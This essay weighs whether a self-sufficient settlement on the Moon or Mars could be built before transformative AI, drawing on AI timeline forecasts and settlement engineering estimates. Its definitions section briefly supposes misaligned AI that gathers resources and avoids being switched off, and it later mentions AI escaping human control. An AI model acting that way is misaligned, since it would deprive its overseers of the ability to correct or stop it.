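# Whether a self-sufficient space settlement can come before transformative AI

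## The question and the ideas it depends on

A space settlement is a community of people who live permanently off Earth, such as on the Moon, on Mars or in a large structure in orbit. None exists yet. One of the most prominent reasons advocates give for building one is that its people would survive a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has made settling space its corporate purpose. Musk has promised "a self-growing city on the Moon", which Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* quotes with some scorn. A large part of his pay depends on a city on Mars. In January 2026 SpaceX awarded him one billion shares. According to *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* (Ervine, 2026), he can't keep any of them until a permanent colony of one million people lives on Mars, however valuable the company is by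 then.

The philosopher David Thorstad observes in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the risk of human extinction is high attribute most of it to threats such as rogue artificial intelligence and sophisticated bioterrorism. This creates a timing problem for space settlement, because a city on Mars can outlive Earth only once it is self-sufficient, and getting to that point takes a long time. If AI is the greatest danger and arrives decades before the city is self-sufficient, does the city help?

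### Settlements and outposts

A *self-sufficient settlement* is a population beyond Earth that can renew its people, supplies and machines indefinitely without deliveries from Earth. A *supplied outpost* is an inhabited base that would eventually fail without those deliveries. The International Space Station is a supplied outpost. Crews have lived there since 2000, but they depend on cargo ships for food, spare parts and propellant. If the ships stopped coming, the crew would use up the stores and have to go home.

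Musk uses much the same test. At a Mars Society conference in 2020, he said the test of a Martian city is whether it dies out once ships from Earth stop coming, as The Independent reports in *Elon Musk reveals Mars 'acid test'*. He repeated the point in a 2025 interview, covered in Fox News' *Mars is life insurance for life collectively, says Elon Musk*, and added that the ships might stop because civilisation had "died with a bang or a whimper". Deliveries can end even without a disaster on Earth, because a company goes bankrupt or a government loses interest. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, a defence of settling Mars, the philosopher Gottlieb notes that President Nixon cancelled the Apollo programme.

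Even a city of a hundred thousand people is still an outpost if it imports its computer chips, though it would take longer to fail. People on Mars need machines to make breathable air and recycle water, and those machines wear out. To be self-sufficient, the city must make the replacements and the tools that make them. *Industrial closure* is the share of the goods a settlement needs, including the machines that make them, that it can make itself. A settlement with 99 per cent closure could still die if the missing one per cent included a pump seal or an antibiotic.

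The same standard applies to people. Gottlieb expects a colony's early population to come from Earth, but he holds that the colony protects the species only when it can replenish its own population. He considers a large space station between Earth and the Moon as an alternative to Mars, but objects that it would probably need constant resupply from Earth, which would "defeat the purpose".

### What could go wrong with AI

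*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, not by how it works or whether it resembles a human mind. *Superintelligence* is defined by ability, as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, because millions of copies of a system no better than a competent engineer might be enough to remake an economy.

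*Misaligned AI* is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Even without being hostile, a system with a slightly wrong goal may have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both are useful for almost any goal. A very capable system might succeed at both. *Aligned AI* pursues the goals its makers intended, whether or not those goals are good. The *AI transition* is the period in which transformative AI arrives and its effects on who or what holds power become stable.

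The worst outcome of that transition would be an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Thorstad takes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The second part of the definition covers cases in which people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. It also means that a settlement must do more than keep people alive. If a few hundred people survived underground with no prospect of growing in number or governing themselves, humanity would have avoided extinction but might still have lost most of its potential.

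Thorstad opens with a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In one case a war kills 99 per cent of humanity, and in another it kills everybody. Parfit thought the second many times worse, because it also removes every later generation and everything they might have done. A self-sufficient settlement that survived the war would turn the second case into something like the first. A city holding a tiny fraction of humanity could therefore be worth an enormous sum to someone who cares about the distant future.

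Such a city would be a *hedge*, which limits the loss if a danger strikes but does not make the danger less likely. Fire insurance and lifeboats are also hedges. Detecting an incoming asteroid early enough to deflect it is prevention, as is research that makes AI safer.

### The time of perils

The idea that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period owes much to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined that intelligent creatures on many planets discover the laws of nature and almost at once build devices that can alter or wreck their world. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through what Sagan called the time of perils, while others perish.

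Sagan gave examples of dangers on Earth that people recognized only years after creating them. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators, in the 1920s, but scientists did not discover until 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but by his account nobody understood the global consequences of a nuclear war until 1983. His list does not include AI, but he inferred from such delays that people had probably already begun to create other dangers, some perhaps worse, without knowing it.

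Sagan then argues that every civilisation that lasts is "obliged to become spacefaring", because asteroids and comets will sooner or later endanger every inhabited planet. In that passage, spaceflight protects a civilisation only from impacts, while restraint protects it from dangers it makes for itself, such as weapons or gases. A few pages later, Sagan makes the broader claim that the technology that lets humans destroy themselves has arrived at the same time as the technology that lets them postpone or avoid destruction by going somewhere else. Much of the later case for settlement depends on this broader claim.

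Later writers turned Sagan's story into the *time of perils* hypothesis, which is that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk by 2100 at one in six. The risk per century that remains after the perilous period is called the *post-peril risk*. Thorstad, who has modelled the hypothesis mathematically, doubts that the arguments he examines support such a steep fall.

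Space settlement is one proposed way to end the perilous period. *Time of perils*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces researcher Carl Shulman's list of developments that could together bring the risk close to zero within a few centuries. The list includes space colonisation, because a disaster in one place would no longer reach everyone, and aligned AI, because it could block misaligned AI.

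### Settlement as insurance

The argument is older than SpaceX. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote in the 1950s that too much of humanity's future depended on one fragile planet, and the physicist Stephen Hawking later warned that people confined to one planet were vulnerable to a supervirus, a nuclear war or a malevolent AI. Both appear in a sceptical *Economist* article that the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary* responds to.

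Sagan gave the fullest early version of the argument. He wrote that if there were self-sufficient communities on many worlds, an impact on one would probably leave the rest untouched, and people elsewhere would learn from a damaged ozone layer on one world to look after their own. He wanted the communities to differ in values and ways of living as well as location, because such variety has helped living things survive before. He called the plan an "insurance policy" and thought its cost modest, less than a doubling of what the spacefaring nations already spent on space. He also thought looking after Earth was urgent on a scale of decades or even years, and he did not offer the plan as a substitute for it.

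Musk's version, set out in the 2017 article *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, is that in the very long run people will either stay on Earth until an extinction event wipes them out or spread to other planets. He said he had no immediate doomsday in mind. SpaceX took up the theme in its prospectus of May 2026, the document it wrote for investors before its first public sale of shares. In a passage that Pakaluk reproduces at length in *Read the Prospectus*, the company calls dependence on one planet a "single point of failure", an engineering term for a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system. It lists asteroid impacts, volcanic activity, solar fluctuations and man-made global conflicts as threats, but not loss of control over AI. Musk has since named that threat too, alongside war and natural disaster, according to Mironov (2026), *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации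 от глобальных катастроф*, a second-hand report for the Russian outlet Vesti. He was speaking in an interview about storing human knowledge on the Moon and Mars, which would protect the knowledge but not people.

Gottlieb's argument is narrower and more careful than either. He was replying to the philosopher Ian Stoner, who had argued that people ought not to colonise Mars because doing so would damage an object of great scientific interest. Gottlieb imagines a newly found pyramid near Giza containing a vial that offers the best hope of curing cancer, but which nobody can reach without destroying the pyramid. He thinks most people would destroy it even if the chance of success were only 30 per cent, and that the survival of the species matters more than a cure for cancer. The 30 per cent represents what he regards as a cautious estimate of a Mars colony's chances, which he does not derive.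 He concludes that colonising Mars is permissible, but leaves open whether anyone has a duty to do it. Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, has since attacked the premise that such a duty would depend on.

Gottlieb also argues for starting a colony before a threat appears, because a species that waited until it spotted an asteroid might run out of time. He compares this to buying health insurance before becoming gravely ill. His advice assumes that the danger leaves time to prepare.

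Simple algebra shows why natural disasters suit the argument so well. Let *p* be the chance that some danger wipes out everyone on Earth, *s* the chance that a settlement is already self-sufficient when that happens, and *d* the chance that such a settlement escapes the same danger. With a settlement, the risk of extinction is *p*(1 − *sd*) instead of *p*. If *s* and *d* are both one half, the settlement removes a quarter of the risk. If either is zero, it removes none, whatever the other is.

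For an asteroid, *d* is close to one, because one that hits Earth can't go on to hit Mars. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post, natural hazards threaten humanity with extinction at a rate not much above one in a million per year, or about one in ten thousand per century. A century's delay in building a settlement would therefore add roughly that much risk, and *s* would still be nearly one.

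A nearby supernova could reach both Earth and Mars. Cato Institute's *SpaceX*, an essay written for the share sale, lists a dying star among the reasons to spread out, but the two planets share the same star, so settling Mars would not help. Stoner doubts that an impact like the one that ended the dinosaurs would kill every human, because humans have what he says the dinosaurs lacked, which is blankets. Gottlieb answers that the fair comparison is with bunkers stocked for thousands of years, which are much harder to arrange. Stoner's doubt still matters, because it makes a small *p* smaller. The better reply is that one settlement protects against many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of, while a programme to deflect asteroids protects only against asteroids.

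Human-made dangers are more likely, and they cast more doubt on the other two terms. Gottlieb is right that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars. But people can aim a weapon at a settlement, and the Uehiro Centre's post, which is sympathetic to settlement, concedes that a malevolent AI would be unlikely to attack one world and leave the other alone.

With AI, *s* depends on how likely a settlement is to become self-sufficient before transformative AI arrives, and both dates are uncertain. The value of *d* depends on which threats distance protects against. Tens of millions of kilometres of vacuum will stop a virus carried by people, but software can cross that distance by radio in minutes, and a superintelligence might build its own spacecraft.

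The dates may also be linked. A settlement depends on Earth largely because it lacks skilled labour and factories, and advanced AI could supply both. If AI-directed robots can build more robots and factories, physical production could grow faster and faster, which is called an *industrial explosion*. A city that would otherwise take generations to build might then follow soon after the AI. The city would still have come after transformative AI, and its people would rely from the start on the systems that built it.

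## When transformative AI is expected

A settlement becomes self-sufficient before transformative AI only if people build it quickly or the AI comes late. For a project that takes decades, the chance that the AI comes after 2040 or 2060 matters much more than whether it comes in 2028 or 2033, so the late tail of a forecast is more relevant here than its median.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. Its best-known member is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027*, the group's best-known work, is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. In August 2026, three members published separate forecasts. The forecasts use the same model and most of the same evidence, but the late ends of their ranges differ by forty years.

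### The milestones

The group forecasts when AI will reach four levels of ability. The first is *Automated Coder*, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, *Superhuman AI Researcher*, is defined by much the same test, applied to the company's research staff. The third, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the last is superintelligence.

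TED-AI is the closest of these to transformative AI, since a system that could do all white-collar work would probably remake the economy. The two are not equivalent, because transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, which may come years after the ability to produce them. An Automated Coder could exist for some time while the world stayed much as it is now.

### From a coding speed-up to a date

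The group's model first relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a set success rate. The time horizon is growing fast, but nobody knows how long it would need to be for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore prefer to start from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady interval, and extrapolate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

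Kokotajlo's three inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so the uplift would go from 2 in August 2026 to 20 in May 2028.

Each input is partly a guess. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave an average of 4. Anthropic's surveys also suggest that the uplift above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthen the doubling time to three and a half months, because the model behind the later figure was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo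 uses five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think the doubling is slower.

The estimated date depends little on these guesses. If the present uplift were only 1.04, reaching the required level would take nearly nine doublings, and the date would be spring 2030. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the doubling time would have to exceed three years to push the date to 2040. A late arrival therefore requires the trend to break or slow dramatically.

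In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more coding, and faster research speeds up progress. The AI Futures Project can also run the model on time horizons or on the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. This agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but it is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and admit they may have unconsciously favoured views they already held.

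### The forecasts of August 2026

For Automated Coder, the three authors gave these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are a little over two years apart, while the 90th percentiles range from 2030 to 2070. Most of that spread reflects how much each author trusts the model. Lifland sets his dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes nobody has noticed, and for the possibility that training data will improve more slowly than algorithms. He did the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. His own estimate was 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to right. Halstead's version of the model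 gave a 70 per cent chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He found that too confident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 per cent.

TED-AI comes after Automated Coder, but perhaps not long after. Halstead argues that a gap of five years or more becomes quite unlikely once AI also speeds up chip design and production. His simulations cap the gap at two, five or ten years, or leave it uncapped, with equal probability. He also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case some research steps can't be hurried. On this view, most of the uncertainty about when TED-AI arrives comes from not knowing when Automated Coder will.

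All these forecasts assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They leave out government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, including the one the group proposes in *AI 2040*. The chance that transformative AI arrives late must therefore be higher than the table implies.

Forecast dates have moved a good deal, both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about a year and a half. New time-horizon measurements explain part of this change. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated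 Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

### The November revision

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to a summary on the news blog Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR's full report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

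Doubling the pace of AI progress would be a large change, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If growth in computing power stays the same, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving them takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so this speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. If the effect compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

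Four days after her post, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

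They combined several methods to reach these figures. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only those runs of their existing model in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which was their reading of METR's result. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. That last figure deserves less weight than the others. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. A surprise that large may mean that AI is moving faster than anyone thought or that the model is wrong, and selecting the few runs that match doesn't distinguish between the two. The forecasters looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

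A one-off gain from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, may also explain METR's measurement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments begun that year and still updated, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same gain a year later, with little help from AI systems doing research. Two other findings fit this reading. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old rate when it includes models from all developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

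If nostalgebraist is right, the evidence for compounding is much weaker, but the near-term dates wouldn't move very far. Lifland and colleagues calculate that even if Anthropic's progress doesn't accelerate beyond its recent pace, a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably still arrive by the end of 2027. That calculation relies on an estimate of how quickly AI is acquiring *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and taste is much harder to measure than coding ability.

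### The fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the *pretraining loss* of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

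In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

It is less clear how much this helps predict when transformative AI will arrive. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and loss doesn't measure what the model gains from this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's falling loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent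 research tool but sees several drawbacks in using it as the basis for limits on AI.

AI may also have contributed little to the bend in OpenAI's curve. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. When it fixed the problem, two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power could have taken effect together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample. Broader indexes of ability don't show the same bend. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*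 (2026).

Nobody can yet use a loss to predict when TED-AI will arrive, but the figures weaken one argument for a late arrival. OpenAI's pretraining has improved by a large margin since GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz observes that it had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which a sceptic could have taken as a sign that one of the main sources of progress had run out.

### The case for a late arrival

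A person can accept all these measurements and still expect the transformation to take decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold such a view, which they call "AI as normal technology". They argue that a new ability changes the economy only after firms have built products around it and people have reorganised their work, as happened with electricity. Faster research at an AI company therefore does little to make hospitals adopt AI sooner or regulators approve it sooner.

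An Automated Coder might arrive on schedule and be followed by a long wait for TED-AI, because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. METR's tests in November included work that calls for more judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

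The same round of tests offers little evidence that progress will stop soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure, and that the time horizon was still growing exponentially. Earlier in the year, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) had re-examined METR's claim that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling every seven months. The concern that growth may level off is reasonable, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it begins to flatten. But METR's more recent doubling time is about four months, so growth has not flattened yet.

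Data may be a more serious obstacle. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of large models, AI researchers who invent clever designs will speed up progress less than the simple models imply, unless they are equally good at producing data. Lifland lengthens his forecast with this bottleneck in mind. Progress may also be slowed because some algorithms help only in very large training runs, which makes them expensive to discover. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that this effect is real but probably small.

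*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, February 2026) reduces the AI Futures Model to eight parameters. Its date is also later than the November forecasts, by about five years, but still well before 2040. Kwa published it before most of the year's evidence appeared.

Experts' answers in surveys depend heavily on the question. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), a self-published report and not a strong source, notes that the median moves by more than seventy years when the question changes from AI that can do all cognitive tasks to the full automation of all occupations. The report's own estimates also vary by milestone. Its forecast is 2031 to 2034 for AI that can do knowledge work and software engineering, and its median for an economic revolution is between 2038 and 2048.

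Forecasters' recent record also supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. The AI Futures Project was also slightly too optimistic, since by its own reckoning events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. This record covers a short period and tests predictions about AI models more than predictions about the economy. It gives little reason to add years to forecasts of AI ability, but leaves open how long the economic effects will take.

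### The chance of arrival after 2040, 2060 and 2080

None of these forecasters gives a probability for 2060 or 2080, but their August percentiles imply some bounds. Kokotajlo must put the chance that Automated Coder will not have arrived by the start of 2040 below 10 per cent. Halstead must put it between 10 and 20 per cent, and Lifland between 10 and 50 per cent. Lifland must also give at least a 10 per cent chance to dates after 2060, and at most 10 per cent to dates after 2080.

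More exact figures require an assumption about the shape of the tail. A lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, is a common choice. The table below comes from fitting one to the waiting time from August 2026, using Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 50 and 90 per cent dates and Halstead's 80 and 90 per cent dates.

| Automated Coder still to come at the start of | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
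| Kokotajlo | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Halstead | about 15% | about 8% | about 5% |
| Lifland | about 25% | about 13% | about 8% |

The November evidence should lower these numbers, but it is hard to say by how much, because it mostly concerns what happens if present trends continue, and the late tail accounts for the possibility that they don't.

The gap between an Automated Coder and an economic transformation, by contrast, makes the expected date later. A ten-year gap would be long by the AI Futures Project's standards and short by those of Narayanan and Kapoor. With that gap, Lifland's forecast implies a 50 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives after 2040, about 17 per cent after 2060 and 10 per cent after 2080. The resulting median of 2040 is close to the Futures of Intelligence median for an economic revolution.

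If nobody deliberately slows development, the sources support a probability of about 1 to 50 per cent that transformative AI arrives after 2040, 1 to 17 per cent after 2060, and 1 to 10 per cent after 2080. The low ends are closest to Kokotajlo's view, rounded up because two percentiles can't justify near-certainty about events decades away. The high ends could rise further if the economy takes as long to absorb AI as it took to absorb electricity. That would delay AI's economic effects, but an AI able to escape human control could still exist long before most firms had reorganised around it.

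## When a settlement could live without Earth

AI forecasters can extend trends measured every few months, but a self-sufficient settlement has no such trend because not even a supplied outpost exists beyond Earth orbit. Anyone estimating the date has to start from announced plans and engineering studies of what a settlement would need. They also have to assume that people and ordinary machines do the work, without transformative AI.

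### Announced dates and how they have held up

Musk has announced the earliest dates. In July 2026 he said that SpaceX would take thousands of people to the Moon and Mars within ten years (Folk, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, Forbes México, 2026). He hoped to have as many as tens of thousands at a Moon base, but admitted that this was a rather outrageous number given that only about a dozen people had ever been there.

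In February of that year, Musk announced that SpaceX had changed its plans and would build a city on the Moon before one on Mars, because he thought a lunar city could be built in under ten years and a Martian one would take twenty or more. Ships can leave for the Moon about every ten days, but they can leave for Mars only when the planets line up, about every 26 months. Engineers who get something wrong on Mars may therefore have to wait two years to try again.

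Musk's earlier dates for Mars have not held up. In 2017 he aimed to land two cargo ships there in 2022 and people in 2024. At the end of 2020 he was highly confident of landing people by 2026. In September 2024 he said the first Starships, SpaceX's very large new rockets, would leave for Mars without crew in two years, and a self-sustaining city would follow in about twenty. No Starship has left Earth orbit. If the first one sets off for Mars at the next opportunity, around the end of 2028, that step will have taken more than eleven years from 2017, instead of the five Musk expected.

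NASA's dates have slipped too. In 2019 the US government told the agency to land people on the Moon by 2024. NASA now plans a test flight in Earth orbit, Artemis III, in 2027 and a landing, Artemis IV, in early 2028. Two astronauts would spend about a week on the surface, according to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), an engineering study by Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. NASA will not choose between SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

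Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, although an engine shut down early and SpaceX cut the flight short, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). On the next flight, in November, the spacecraft circled Earth for most of a day and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it in mechanical arms. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) describes this as the first such catch. SpaceX did not recover the booster, the lower half of the rocket, on that flight. It had caught three boosters of an earlier version and reflown two of them, as David notes in *Starship Flight 15* (2026), but it has never recovered both halves from one launch.

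Starship also has to refuel in orbit before it can carry a heavy load to the Moon or Mars. A March 2026 audit of the lunar lander, summarised by Turyshev, described more than ten tanker flights for a single landing. At that time, SpaceX had not yet demonstrated transferring supercold propellant between ships.

SpaceX wants Starship to cut launch costs to a tenth of those of Falcon 9, its current main rocket, as Wall reports in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (2026). The benefit to a settlement depends on how much of its budget goes on launches. Turyshev calculates that a tenfold cut in launch costs lowers the total cost by 18 per cent if launches account for a fifth of it, and by 72 per cent if they account for four-fifths. Cheap launches also weaken the motive for independence, because a settlement that can import a pump cheaply has less reason to build a pump factory.

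### From supplied outpost to independence

Musk's and NASA's dates are for people arriving, which is an early step toward self-sufficiency. Turyshev divides the path into six stages. At each stage, the builders must show that they meet its requirements before they commit to the next, and they must keep meeting all the earlier ones.

| Stage | What the builders must demonstrate |
|---|---|
| Design and robotic preparation | Machines produce usable output in local conditions and recover from faults |
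| Transit and arrival | Shelter, power, stores and a refuge or way home work before the crew leaves Earth |
| Establishment | New equipment arrives faster than old equipment wears out |
| Continued occupation and expansion | The base survives a missed delivery and then rebuilds its reserves |
| Population regeneration | People complete healthy lives there, and the settlement can lose part of a generation and still pass on its skills |
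| Increasing independence | The settlement renews its essential goods, and the machines that make them, while imports stop |

A base that has passed only the first four stages is still a supplied outpost.

Turyshev's rule for dating such a path is to list every task, note which tasks must wait for others, and add up the durations along each chain of dependent tasks. The settlement is ready no earlier than *t*₀ + max Σ*τ*, where *t*₀ is the starting date, each *τ* is the length of one task, and max Σ*τ* is the total length of the longest chain. Because work on separate chains can go on at the same time, money and effort bring the date forward only if they shorten the longest chain.

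The first crewed trip to Mars shows how the rule works. Suppose robots go ahead to set up shelter and power, and controllers test the equipment for six months before the crew leaves. On the slow, fuel-saving route, the robots travel for 259 days, so the tests end about 14 months after launch. The crew then has to wait for the planets to line up again and travel for another 259 days, arriving 2.9 years after the robots set out. If the tests take 687 days instead, the crew misses that launch window and arrives after five years. Turyshev concludes that a first crewed mission between 2036 and 2046 is "at most a low-confidence development opportunity".

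### Equipment for a thousand people

Turyshev estimates that a settlement of 1,000 people would need about 30 tonnes of equipment per resident. Half of that is industrial plant, vehicles and tools. The rest includes farm machinery, pressurised rooms, power, cooling, life support and medical gear. The total is about 30,000 tonnes, or about seventy times the mass of the International Space Station.

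On his assumptions, about 5 per cent of the settlement's equipment wears out each year, which is 1.5 tonnes per resident. If the population also grows by 1 per cent a year, the newcomers need equipment too, and the settlement needs about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year. Food and other consumables are additional.

Wear also limits how large the settlement can become. Let *K* be the stock of working equipment and *P* the amount that factories and deliveries add each year. The stock changes by *P* − 0.0503*K* a year, so it stops growing when wear equals additions, at *K* = *P*/0.0503. A settlement that starts with 3,000 tonnes and adds 1,000 a year levels off at about 19,900 tonnes and never reaches 30,000. If it adds 3,000 a year instead, it reaches 30,000 tonnes in about 13 years. Without wear, reaching 30,000 tonnes would take 27 years in the first case and nine in the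 second.

These figures depend heavily on how long machines last on another world, which nobody has measured, so Turyshev tries a range of lifetimes. The 13 years become 11 with the longest-lasting equipment in his range and 60 with the shortest-lived. He starts counting only once the first 3,000 tonnes are at work and the supply of 3,000 tonnes a year has begun. Each year's supply has about seven times the mass of the International Space Station.

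With 20-tonne loads, the size that most studies of crewed Mars landings consider, delivering the equipment and starting supplies would take 1,529 successful landings. At 100 landings per opportunity, this would take more than 32 years, and the first deliveries would be wearing out long before the last arrived. SpaceX hopes to land 100 tonnes at a time with Starship, which would cut the number of landings to about 306 and the period to six and a half years. The heaviest robots landed on Mars so far weigh about a tonne. But if Starship meets that goal, transport will not hold back a base of a thousand people.

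A city of a million people needs 30 million tonnes of equipment. In Turyshev's example, the city's population grows steadily over a century and it imports all its equipment. In the final year it needs 18,100 cargo landings, but only 100 passenger flights for that year's new residents. The city on which Musk's pay depends would therefore have to make most of its own equipment to exist, even if nobody wanted it to be independent.

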